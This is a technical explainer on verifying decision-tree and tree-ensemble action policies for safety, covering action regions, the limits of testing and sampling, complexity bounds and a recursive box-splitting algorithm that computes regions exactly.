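# Verifying decision-tree and tree-ensemble controllers by computing their action regions

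## What verifying a learned controller means, and why running it on every state is out of reach

A learned controller is a function produced by machine learning that picks an action in every state of its environment. The environment may be a road, a warehouse or a board game, and the action may be turning a steering wheel or moving a block. Most such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Researchers call the result a policy. Training tends to produce good behaviour in the situations it covered, but it gives no guarantee about any others.

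Verifying a controller means proving, after training, that it never causes a specified kind of harm. Most work on this concerns neural networks. A smaller line of research, much of it from Saarland University in Germany, instead uses decision trees and sums of decision trees, because the states in which they choose each action can be computed from the trees themselves. This is useful for safety proofs because running the controller on every state is infeasible.

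A proof about a controller can cover a single decision or a whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that steers by laser distance sensors. A single-decision property is that the robot doesn't pick "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. Checking this doesn't require a description of how the robot moves. A whole-run property is that the robot never collides, whichever permitted starting point it begins from. A controller can pass the single-decision check at every step and still fail over a whole run, because small errors add up. Checking whole runs requires a model of the environment, and the number of states to consider grows so fast that Marzari and colleagues regard scale as the main obstacle. The properties discussed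 from here on are whole-run properties.

### States, actions and uncertain outcomes

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) use a fixed list of variables, each with a lowest and a highest value. A state assigns each variable a whole number within its range, and the state space is the set of all such assignments. Its size is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so every added variable multiplies it.

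One test case in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) is a delivery task called Transport. A truck drives along a straight road with ten locations and has to carry 15 packages over a bridge between the last two, with at most one package aboard at each crossing. The variables are the truck's position, its load and the number of packages at each location. If the load and the counts each range from 0 to 15, there are 10 × 16¹¹ states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of 10¹⁴ states for Transport, which is consistent with this count.

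An action is a name, such as "pick up" or "drive forward". One or more operators define what it does to the state. Each operator has a guard, the name of its action and an update. The guard is a condition on the state, built from comparisons such as 2x + y ≤ 7 joined by "and", "or" and "not". The update computes each variable's new value as a sum of multiples of the old values plus a constant. For example, the guard for picking up at location 3 would require the truck and at least one package to be there, and the update would add 1 to the load and subtract 1 from the number of packages at location 3. A state, an action and a next state form a transition if some operator for that action has a guard that holds in the state and an update that yields the next state.

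One action may have many operators. If their guards exclude one another, the action has different effects in different states, as picking up does at each of the ten locations. If two guards hold at once, either update may happen. Vinzent and colleagues use overlapping guards in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Each action that moves a block has an extra operator in which the move fails and a counter for that block's moving costs goes up by one.

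A controller counts as safe in this setting only if no unsafe run is possible, however improbable. In Racetrack, a task in which a car must get round a small map without hitting a wall, Vinzent and colleagues left out the usual slippery road, on which any action may fail. With the slippery road, there is always a run in which every action fails and the car crashes, so no controller could have met this standard. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), a later paper from the same group, extends verification from whether an unsafe run can happen to how probable it is.

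### The controller and the property to prove

A controller is a function π that maps each state to one action. Under a fixed controller, only the transitions (s, a, s′) with π(s) = a remain. For example, if four actions are available in a state and each has two possible outcomes, the environment has eight transitions from that state. The controlled system keeps only the two for the action π chooses, so the next state is still uncertain.

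Verification tries to prove a reach-avoid property of the remaining transitions. Three conditions on states define the property by specifying the start states, the unsafe states and the goal states. A controller is unsafe if some sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ begins in a start state, ends in an unsafe state, follows only remaining transitions and contains no goal state before sₙ. Otherwise it is safe. Because n can be 0, a controller is unsafe if any start state is unsafe. In Transport, the truck and all the packages start on the near side of the bridge, possibly with some packages already aboard, and a state is unsafe if the truck is crossing with two or more packages.

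The goal condition is a fairly recent addition. The 2022 definition had only start and unsafe states, and under it a controller could fail because of something that happened after it had finished its job. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, changed this, since in practice a run stops at the goal. (They and Schubert and Höller differ on one small point. A state that is both a goal and unsafe counts as a violation for Schubert and Höller, and does not for Vinzent and Hoffmann.)

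Despite its name, the property does not require the controller to reach the goal. The goal is in the definition only because unsafe states stop counting once it is reached. A truck that stays parked for ever satisfies the property. So does one that shuttles between two locations, and Putrich and colleagues point out that a safe controller may go round in circles. A controller can also satisfy the property by picking an action that is impossible in the current state, because that ends the run.

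A controller that has been verified safe can still fail to reach its goal, so goal-reaching has to be measured separately. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repaired tree controllers step by step until they found no more unsafe behaviour. In a task with a truck on an icy two-way road, a verifier proved the repaired controller safe, but the controller reached its goal in 13.8% of sampled runs, down from 17.2% before the repair. In a version of Blocksworld with eight blocks, the repairs cut the share of start states with unsafe runs from 1.3% to zero. The share of runs that reached the goal also dropped, from 91.8% to 37.3%, because the repaired controller fell into cycles.

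These definitions don't depend on the internal structure of π, so *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) could use the same property for tree ensembles that earlier work had used for neural networks. The controller's structure starts to matter when we try to prove that the property holds.

### Action regions

The action region of an action a is the set of all states in which the controller π picks a, {s : π(s) = a}. Schubert and Höller call it a policy region. Since π assigns exactly one action to every state, the regions do not overlap and together cover the state space.

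The regions hold the same information as the controller, grouped by action. Evaluating π gives the action for one state at a time, whereas a region contains all the states where π outputs a given action. The one-decision check on the robot then amounts to testing whether the region of "forward" contains any state with an obstacle directly ahead. For whole runs, one can split a large set of states by region and apply to each piece the operators of its own action, which gives every possible next state in a handful of operations.

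This approach is useful only if the regions have short descriptions, which they may well have. In Transport, the condition "load = 0" describes about 1.1 × 10¹³ states in three symbols. If a controller drove backward exactly when the truck was empty, the same condition would describe its region for that action. The difficulty is discovering that this is the region.

### Why a black box needs one evaluation per state

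If the controller is a black box, one can only enter a state and read off the action. Schubert and Höller note that obtaining its action regions then requires evaluating the controller on every state, which is infeasible for large state spaces.

A procedure that evaluates the controller on every state except one, t, can return wrong regions. Two controllers can agree on every other state while one picks "drive forward" in t and the other picks "drop". The procedure gets the same answers from both, so it returns the same regions for both, and those regions are wrong for at least one of them. Choosing the queries more cleverly does not help, because the argument applies to whichever state the procedure skips.

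Training usually yields controllers that treat similar states alike. If a controller picks "drive forward" with three packages at location 5 and again with five, it probably does so with four. A proof, however, has to establish exactly which states get the same action, and testing some states can't guarantee the action in the others. That guarantee has to come from the weights of a network or the thresholds of a tree, so a verifier can't treat the controller as a black box.

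Treating the controller as a black box and running it on every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten variables with 16 values each, such as the package counts at the truck's ten locations, give 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million evaluations a second, running the controller on all of them takes about 13 days, which is slow but feasible, although storing one byte per state would take 1.1 terabytes. Fifteen such variables give 2⁶⁰ states and take about 36,500 years. A thousand machines would reduce that to 36.5 years, but each added variable multiplies the work by 16, so three more would more than cancel the gain.

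Some benchmarks in this field are within the limit and others exceed it. The sizes below are lower bounds from Putrich and colleagues, and the times assume the same rate of a million evaluations a second.

| Task | States, at least | Time to evaluate all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga (sorting aircraft parts for a factory), smallest version | 10⁴ | a hundredth of a second |
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 10⁸ | under 2 minutes |
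| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 10¹⁰ | about 3 hours |
| Transport | 10¹⁴ | about 3 years |
| Truck on a one-way line, small version | 10¹⁵ | about 32 years |
| Truck on a one-way line, large version | 10⁴⁴ | about 3 × 10³⁰ years |

In terms of time, brute force is practical for the top three rows, but no conceivable machine could finish the bottom row. When a variable can take any real value in an interval, as in a robot task that Jain and colleagues added to the benchmarks, the state space is infinite, so the states cannot all be checked one by one.

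Verification can be impractical even with full access to a controller's internals. For neural networks, researchers can compute the exact set of inputs that lead to an unwanted output, but the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the number of inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task in Marzari and colleagues' comparison, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and covered about 90% of the set, with a small error. This partial coverage is a problem for a safety proof because the uncovered part may contain the states that matter.

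### What a clean sample proves

One alternative to running a controller on every state is to test it on a large random sample of runs. If a share p of all runs is unsafe, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so 10,000 safe runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than roughly 3 runs in 10,000 are unsafe. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so a claim of one in a million takes about three million safe runs.

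Such a claim is good enough for many purposes. It takes little computation, works for any controller, and needs only a simulator. But the failure rate depends on how the tester sampled the start states and outcomes. Transport has more than 11.7 million start states. If each led to a single run, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow about 3,500 start states from which the truck breaks the load limit on the bridge. A depot that loaded its truck in one of those 3,500 ways every morning would have a failure rate of 100%.

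More sampling closes this gap very slowly. A 95% chance of hitting a single bad state among N takes about 3N random draws, which is three times the work of visiting every state once. Sampling is even less effective when outcomes are uncertain. If a crash requires ten slips in a row and each slip has a one in ten chance, only one run in ten billion will show it on average, and 10,000 runs will almost certainly look clean. A risk that small may be acceptable, but the estimate assumes that the chance of a slip is correct and that slips are independent, and neither is obvious on an icy road. The reach-avoid property does not depend on these assumptions, because it covers every outcome that the model permits.

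Sampling is much better at showing that a controller is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Putrich and colleagues tried to verify 26 neural controllers, and for 21 of them the verifier had not finished after 24 hours. Sampled runs showed that 18 of those 21 were unsafe. The other three remained undecided, because finding no unsafe run in a sample does not prove that a controller is safe.

Cascioli and colleagues tested most directly what a search by runs can miss. Their repair procedure uses fuzzing, which generates runs and steers the uncertain outcomes towards unsafe states, so it is better than plain sampling at finding unsafe runs. They ran the procedure once with fuzzing alone and once with a verifier as well, then checked each resulting controller from a separate set of start states, 10,000 on most tasks. For each start state they enumerated everything the controller could reach,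 or sampled 100 runs where that was infeasible. On the icy two-way road, the controller repaired with fuzzing alone was still unsafe from 29.3% of the start states. Adding the verifier reduced this to zero and produced a proof that the final controller was safe.

That was the only task where the verifier affected this figure. On every other task with reported results, fuzzing alone did as well with a fraction of the computation, so it makes sense to fuzz first. But Cascioli and colleagues warn that a controller can score 0% on their 10,000 start states and still be unsafe.

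### Visiting only the states that the controller can reach

A better reply to the black-box argument is that a safety proof does not need the whole of every region, because what the controller would do in states it never enters does not matter. One can evaluate the controller at the start states, follow every possible outcome of the action it picks, and repeat this from each new state until no new ones appear. If the search ends without reaching an unsafe state, it is a full proof that the controller is safe, and it uses the controller only as a black box.

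Vinzent and colleagues tested this idea with a program that listed the start states using a constraint solver, followed the controller from each one through every possible outcome, and recorded visited states to avoid repeating work. On Racetrack, with 1,000 start states and no uncertainty about outcomes, the program verified each controller in less than a second. It ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every other task.

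Running the controller on every state fails even for Blocksworld with six blocks, which has only 202 start states, because each move may succeed or fail. A run of 20 moves can unfold in up to 2²⁰ ways, about a million. Many of these would normally lead back to the same few states, and the record of visited states would catch the repeats. In this task, however, two runs that reach the same arrangement of blocks after different failures are in different states, because their cost counters differ. If each of the six counters could take ten values, there would be up to a million states for every arrangement of the blocks.

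In Transport, the difficulty is the number of start states. Fifteen interchangeable packages can be distributed among the nine near-side locations and the truck in 1,307,504 ways, and the truck can be in nine positions, which gives 11,767,536 start states, matching the reported figure. But if packages neither appear nor vanish, only about 33 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁴ states can ever occur. Checking them all would take about half a minute at a million evaluations a second, and a leaner program with more memory could presumably finish. The search probably failed on this task because of the 4-gigabyte limit, so the size of a state space on paper can greatly overstate the difficulty of a proof.

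Doubling the task to 20 locations and 30 packages brings the number of start states alone to about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. Visiting each of them once would take more than 11 years, without following any of the truck's moves. Cascioli and colleagues report that in all their benchmarks, even with the controller fixed, there are too many reachable states to enumerate, because of the many start states, the uncertain outcomes or both. To finish on tasks this large, a search has to advance many states in one operation, which requires a representation of the action regions that is much shorter than a list of states.

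## How decision trees and tree ensembles divide the states among actions

The structure of a decision tree gives a short description of its action regions. The tree is a flowchart in which each inner node tests whether one variable is below a fixed threshold, as in x < 5, and has one branch for "yes" and one for "no". To evaluate a state, one starts at the first node, the root, and follows the branches that match the state's values until reaching a leaf, a node with no test. In the controllers that Schubert and Höller verify, each leaf holds a score vector, a list with one number for each action. A single-tree controller picks the action with the highest score in the leaf that the state reaches.

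For example, suppose the variables x and y each range over the whole numbers from 0 to 9, which gives 100 states, and the actions are a and b. A small tree might first test x < 5. If this is true, the state reaches a leaf with scores of 1 for a and 0 for b, written (1, 0). Otherwise, the tree tests y < 4 and ends in (0, 1) if that is true and (1, 0) if it is false. In the state x = 7, y = 2, this controller picks b.

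### One box per leaf

A state reaches a leaf if it gives the right answer to every test on the path from the root. Each test compares one variable with a constant, so these conditions amount to one interval for each variable. The set of states that satisfy them is a box. The small tree has three:

- x < 5 with any y, which contains 50 states and belongs to a;
- x ≥ 5 and y < 4, which contains 20 states and belongs to b;
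- x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 4, which contains 30 states and belongs to a.

The region of b is therefore the middle box, and the region of a is the other two together.

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compute all the boxes in one walk through the tree. The root's box is the whole state space, and each child's box is its parent's with one interval changed. After a test x < 5, the "yes" child's interval for x ends at 5 unless it already ended earlier, and the "no" child's interval starts at 5 unless it already started later. For n nodes and d variables, this takes time proportional to n × d, regardless of the number of states. If x and y each had a million values, there would be 10¹² states, but the small tree would still have three boxes.

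The regions are boxes only because each test involves a single variable. A test such as x + y < 7 would cut the state space diagonally. Trees with such tests exist, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) note in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take a lot of computation to construct. Thresholds may be fractions, but when the variables are whole numbers, Schubert and Höller round the thresholds up. This changes nothing, because a whole number is below 3.4 exactly when it is below 4.

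A single tree's decisions are easy to check from its boxes. The robot never picks "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead if none of the "forward" leaves' boxes overlap the states where that condition holds. When the condition is itself a box, each check just compares intervals, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 quick checks.

### Adding several trees

A single tree is often not good enough as a controller because trees tend to overfit, matching their training data so closely that they do worse on new data. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) give this as their reason for studying tree ensembles in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*. A tree ensemble evaluates several trees on the same state, adds up their score vectors and picks the action with the highest total. With K trees T₁, …, T_K, the total for action i in state s is T₁(s)ᵢ + … + T_K(s)ᵢ.

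Random forests and gradient boosting are two ways to train such an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a different random part of the data and averages the trees' scores. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their scores. A verifier can treat both alike, because dividing every action's total score by the number of trees does not change which action scores highest.

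The running example is the following ensemble of three trees, which uses the same 100 states and two actions as before.

| Tree | Test | Scores (a, b) if yes | Scores (a, b) if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < 5 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | y < 4 | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | x < 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

In the state x = 7, y = 6, the leaves give (0, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 0.5). The total is (3, 2.5), so the controller picks a, even though two of the three trees have a higher score for b. No single leaf determines the action, so predicting it requires knowing which leaf the state reaches in every tree.

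A choice of one leaf from each tree is a leaf combination, which much of the literature calls an output configuration. Its box is the intersection of the boxes of its leaves. All states in this box get the same total and therefore the same action. But the box may be empty, because leaves of different trees can have incompatible conditions. In the running example, no state has both x ≥ 5 and x < 2, so two of the eight leaf combinations have empty boxes.

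| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | States | Total (a, b) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 5 | y < 4 | x < 2 | 8 | (3, 2) | a |
| x < 5 | y < 4 | x ≥ 2 | 12 | (3, 2.5) | a |
| x < 5 | y ≥ 4 | x < 2 | 12 | (6, 0) | a |
| x < 5 | y ≥ 4 | x ≥ 2 | 18 | (6, 0.5) | a |
| x ≥ 5 | y < 4 | x < 2 | 0 | none | none |
| x ≥ 5 | y < 4 | x ≥ 2 | 20 | (0, 4.5) | b |
| x ≥ 5 | y ≥ 4 | x < 2 | 0 | none | none |
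| x ≥ 5 | y ≥ 4 | x ≥ 2 | 30 | (3, 2.5) | a |

The six non-empty boxes cover all 100 states without overlapping, because each state reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) states this property as a lemma for every tree ensemble. An action's region is therefore the union of the boxes where that action has the highest total. For b, this is the single box x ≥ 5 and y < 4, which contains 20 states. The other 80 states belong to a.

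These regions are the same as those of the small tree with three leaves. The ensemble uses five leaf combinations to describe the region of a, although two boxes are enough, and tree 3 changes the totals but never the action. One can therefore sometimes replace an ensemble with a compact single tree before verifying it. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that gives the same output as an ensemble everywhere. A single tree with the same output always exists, because one can attach a copy of tree 2 to each leaf of tree 1, a copy of tree 3 to each leaf of the result, and so on. The resulting tree can be enormous, and finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard (defined below). Even checking that a proposed tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard.

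The exact regions also depend on how the controller breaks ties and rounds numbers. If two actions tie for the highest total, a verifier that breaks the tie differently from the controller would compute different regions. When totals are very close, rounding can determine which action is chosen. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, VoTE, therefore uses the same 32-bit numbers as the software that trained the trees. For random forests, it also adds up the scores before dividing by the number of trees, because dividing first may change the rounding.

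### How many boxes an ensemble can have

One simple upper bound on the number of non-empty leaf combinations is the product of the trees' leaf counts, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the running example. A tree with d tests on every path has 2^d leaves, so K such trees have 2^(d × K) leaf combinations. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives the example of ten trees with 64 leaves each. This ensemble is small by practical standards, but it has 64¹⁰ leaf combinations, or about 10¹⁸.

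The other bound comes from the thresholds. If the trees compare a variable with m distinct thresholds, these cut its range into at most m + 1 intervals. Together, the thresholds of all variables cut the state space into a grid, and Vidal and colleagues note that the number of cells is at most the product of (m + 1) over the variables. Every test in every tree has the same result throughout a cell, so all states in a cell reach the same leaves. Each non-empty leaf combination therefore contains at least one cell, so there are at most as many such combinations as cells. In the running example, x has the thresholds 2 and 5 and y has the single threshold 4, so the bound is 3 × 2 = 6, which equals the number of non-empty combinations.

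*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes each cell with one yes/no bit per threshold, which shows why m thresholds on one variable give m + 1 cells and not 2^m. For example, x < 2 implies x < 5, so only three of the four possible pairs of answers can occur.

The grid can also be finer than necessary. The small three-leaf tree has one threshold for each variable, so its grid has four cells. The tree tests y only when x ≥ 5, so the two cells with x < 5 belong to the same leaf.

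Which bound is lower depends mostly on the number of variables. Ten trees with 64 leaves each contain 630 tests, because a tree has one test fewer than it has leaves. If the state has only two variables, those tests produce at most 316² cells, or about 100,000, compared with 64¹⁰ leaf combinations, or about 10¹⁸. With ten variables and 63 thresholds for each, the grid also has 64¹⁰ cells, so the two bounds are equal. With more variables, the grid bound can be much higher.

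This makes ensembles with few variables much easier to analyse than their number of trees suggests. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns an ensemble of 100 trees that predicts a kind of ground movement from four variables. Even if each tree had just two leaves, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ leaf combinations, or about 10³⁰. But 100 thresholds per variable would give only 101⁴ cells, about 100 million. Chen and colleagues use both bounds to limit the time needed to check whether a small change to an input can alter the output. For K trees with n leaves each and d variables, the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. It is polynomial if the number of either trees or variables stays fixed.

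Whole-number variables limit the grid further. A variable with 16 values has at most 15 useful thresholds, so the grid never has more cells than there are states. If the trees use all of those thresholds, every cell contains a single state and the grid is no better than a list of states. For the Transport task, which has 1.8 × 10¹⁴ states, the smaller of Schubert and Höller's two ensembles has ten trees of depth at most 4, so it has at most 2⁴⁰ leaf combinations, about 1.1 × 10¹². The larger has 20 trees of depth up to 15, so its bound is 2³⁰⁰, which is useless because it far exceeds the number of states.

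Actual counts can be much lower than the leaf bound. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) trained ensembles of trees with depth at most 5 on California housing data with eight variables.

| Trees | Leaf bound, at 32 leaves per tree | Non-empty leaf combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 62,248 |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 173,826 |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 385,214 |

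Each added tree multiplied the count by between two and three, although the bound allows a factor of 32. This is probably because the trees test the same few variables, so most combinations of leaves have contradictory conditions. Three ensembles on one dataset are limited evidence for a general claim, and even doubling with each tree is exponential growth, so 30 more trees would multiply the count by about a billion.

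The housing data had about 20,600 examples, so at least 94% of the eight-tree ensemble's leaf combinations contained no training example. In those boxes, the output is the sum of values from leaves that never occurred together in training.

The depth limit alone is a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests to predict collisions between two vehicles and checked whether small changes around 3,000 test inputs altered the prediction. For 25 trees of depth up to 20, the check took 2,520 seconds. After they added noisy copies of the training examples and retrained the forest with the same limits, the check took 53,387 seconds. They found that many branches of the original trees had stopped well short of the depth limit, which left fewer leaf combinations to check and may explain the difference.

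### Why ensembles are hard in the worst case

It is easy to check whether a given leaf combination's box is empty. Chen and colleagues prove that if the boxes of every pair of its leaves overlap, then all the boxes share at least one state. On each variable, the interval that starts last must overlap the interval that ends first, so some value lies in all the intervals. Choosing a combination is hard because there are so many, and a leaf that looks promising in one tree may rule out every promising leaf in another.

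Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this can make even a basic question intractable. Their proof uses the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. No known method always solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, and such a method would also lead to polynomial-time methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would have the same consequence.

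The proof turns a formula with m clauses into an ensemble with m trees. Each variable of the formula becomes a state variable with the values 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's variables in turn. Only one path through this tree makes the clause false. For "p or not q or r", it is the path with p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. The leaf of that path has the value −m, and all the other leaves have the value 1. The trees' values add up to m if a state satisfies every clause, and to at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if it violates at least one.

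To apply this to a controller, let the total be the score of action b and fix the score of action a at 0. The controller then picks b exactly in the states that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether it ever picks b, and so whether the region of b is empty, is therefore NP-hard, even though each tree has only four leaves and is easy to analyze on its own.

Computing the region's size is even harder, because in this construction the size equals the number of satisfying assignments. Naik and colleagues note that programs that look for one satisfying assignment routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while programs that count them can handle only far smaller ones. A method that computes whole regions in a form that makes counting easy therefore does more work than one that only checks whether a region contains a certain kind of state.

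Shallow trees do not remove the problem, but it is easy to tell whether the controller ever picks b when the trees have depth 1 and there are only two actions. Each tree then depends on a single variable, so one can choose the best value of each variable separately. In the running example, x adds at most 2.5 to b's lead over a (when x ≥ 5), and y adds at most 2 (when y < 4). The largest possible lead is 4.5, so the controller picks b in at least one state.

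With three actions, this shortcut fails. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, use a problem called subset sum to prove that a related question is NP-hard for trees of depth 1, namely whether changing one chosen variable can ever change the output. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, had proved this only for trees of depth 3. Subset sum asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target k. A variation on Varshney and colleagues' proof shows that action regions are equally hard:

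1. Action a always has the score 0.
2. For each number u in the list, there is a variable with the values 0 and 1 and a tree that tests it. If the variable is 1, the tree adds u to the score of b and subtracts u from the score of c.
3. One more tree, with a single leaf, adds −k − 0.5 to the score of b and k − 0.5 to the score of c.

If the chosen numbers add up to U, b's total is U − k − 0.5 and c's is k − 0.5 − U. Action a wins only when both totals are negative, so U must lie strictly between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5. Since U is a whole number, it must equal k. So the region of a is non-empty exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

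These proofs concern the worst case, and an ensemble produced by ordinary training need not be that hard to verify. Varshney and colleagues' tool, which uses general-purpose solvers, can check ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. Other researchers change the ensemble to make it easier to verify. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, use a restricted class of ensembles that can be checked in polynomial time for whether small changes to an input alter the output. Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, shrink ensembles after training, partly because the computation needed for verification often grows exponentially with ensemble size. A proof about the compressed ensemble applies to the controller in use only if that controller is the compressed ensemble or agrees with it in every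 state.

### Listing all the leaf combinations

The most direct approach is to list every non-empty leaf combination and then search the list. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a way to build the list one tree at a time. The method starts with the leaves of one tree, extends each with every leaf of the next tree, and drops any partial combination as soon as its box is empty. The paper proves that this finds all the non-empty combinations and no others. In the running example, taking the trees in the order 1, 3, 2 gives two partial combinations, then three, then six, because the method drops the combination that requires both x ≥ 5 and x < 2 before extending it with the leaves of tree 2.

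Devos and colleagues considered the full list of leaf combinations impractical to build, and their program builds only the parts that look relevant to a given question. *OC-space*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is named after the set of all non-empty leaf combinations, which it calls output configurations. It reports that listing this set is often feasible, although the set can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Many verification questions that previously had their own specialised algorithms can then be answered by simple searches through the same list. In experiments, this general method was sometimes faster than the specialised ones.

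A question about single states takes one pass through the list, so the search time is linear in the list's length. In the running example, checking six rows finds every state in which the controller picks b. A question that compares two states may require checking pairs of rows, which takes quadratic time. To find out whether changing y alone can change the action, one would compare up to 15 pairs, and the two boxes with x ≥ 5 show that it can. The eight-tree housing ensemble would have about 74 billion pairs. *OC-space* reduces this work with spatial indexes, data structures that retrieve boxes by position so that a search can skip most of the others.

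Grouping the boxes in the list by action gives a controller's action regions. But the full list is more detailed than necessary, because it separates boxes with different totals even if they have the same action. In the running example, when x < 5 and y ≥ 4, action a leads b by 6 to 0 and tree 3 can add at most 0.5 to b, so the box doesn't need to be split again at x = 2.

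## Computing the regions by splitting the state space into boxes

Schubert and Höller compute the action regions recursively, without listing every combination of leaves. The recursion starts with the whole state space as one box and splits it at the trees' thresholds. It stops splitting a box at what they call a base case, when a test shows that the controller picks the same action everywhere in the box. The program then adds the box to that action's region, which it stores as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that represents a set of states.

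### The recursion step by step

At each point, the program keeps a box and one current node in each tree. At the start, these are the whole state space and the roots of the trees. The box always contains exactly the states that reach all the current nodes. The program repeats four steps:

1. Test whether the box is a base case. If it is, add it to the region of its action and finish with this box.
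2. Otherwise, choose a tree whose current node is not a leaf. This node has a test such as x < α.
3. Split the box into the states that pass the test and the states that fail it, and drop either part if it is empty.
4. For each remaining part, move the chosen tree to the matching child node and start again from step 1.

A split changes only the interval of the tested variable. The program writes this interval as [l, h), which includes l but not h, so a variable that ranges from 0 to 9 starts with [0, 10). It also rounds the threshold α up to a whole number t. There are three cases:

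- If t ≥ h, every state in the box passes the test. The tree moves to its "yes" child and the box stays the same.
- If l < t < h, the states in [l, t) go to the "yes" child and those in [t, h) go to the "no" child.
- If t ≤ l, every state fails the test. The tree moves to its "no" child and the box stays the same.

In the running example, tree 1 tests x < 5, tree 2 tests y < 4 and tree 3 tests x < 2. No state in a box with x ≥ 5 can pass tree 3's test, so for such a box the program goes straight to that tree's "no" leaf.

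Rounding keeps the check for empty parts reliable. Suppose earlier splits have narrowed the integer variable x to [4, 5), which contains only the value 4, and the next test is x < 4.6. Without rounding, the program would split this interval into [4, 4.6) and [4.6, 5). The second has positive length but contains no whole number, so the program would keep exploring a box without any states. With the threshold rounded up to 5, the program takes only the "yes" branch.

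Every box that the program visits contains at least one state, so every path through the recursion leads to a base case. The number of steps in a path is at most the sum of the trees' depths, because each step moves down one level in one tree. The work therefore depends mainly on the number of final boxes. The recursion needs little memory because the program changes one box in place and restores the old interval when it backtracks, but the regions it builds can still be large.

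### Why the regions are exact

Schubert and Höller prove that the method returns the exact regions if the base-case test meets two conditions. The test must stop the recursion whenever all the current nodes are leaves. Whenever it stops the recursion, it must return the action that the controller picks in every state of the box.

The proof first shows that each state ends up in exactly one final box. The initial box contains all the states. Each split puts every state into one of two parts, and the program drops only empty parts, so it neither loses nor duplicates a state. The recursion ends because the trees are finite and the test stops it at the leaves.

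The region computed for an action a therefore contains exactly the states s with π(s) = a. If the program puts a state s into the region of a, then π(s) = a, because the action returned for a box is correct throughout the box. Conversely, any state s with π(s) = a lies in some final box, and the action returned for that box must be a.

The proof doesn't depend on the order in which the program processes the trees, or on how early the test detects a base case. If the test detects it late, the program creates more boxes than necessary but computes the same regions.

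### Three tests for a base case

The simplest test is to stop only when every current node is a leaf, and then return the action with the highest total. This produces one box for each non-empty leaf combination, regardless of the order of the trees. The running example has six.

Schubert and Höller's "uncatchable leader" test can stop earlier. It uses the accumulated scores A, the sum of the score vectors of all the leaves reached so far. The leader is the action i with the highest accumulated score. In each unresolved tree, meaning one whose current node T is not a leaf, another action j can gain at most

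P_T(j, i) = the largest value of v_j − v_i in any leaf v below T.

Schubert and Höller call this the potential. The test stops if, for every other action j, the potentials P_T(j, i) of the unresolved trees add up to less than i's current lead over j, A_i − A_j. No other action can then equal i's total, whichever leaves a state reaches. The program computes the potentials once, before the recursion, working up from the leaves and taking the larger of the two children's values at each inner node.

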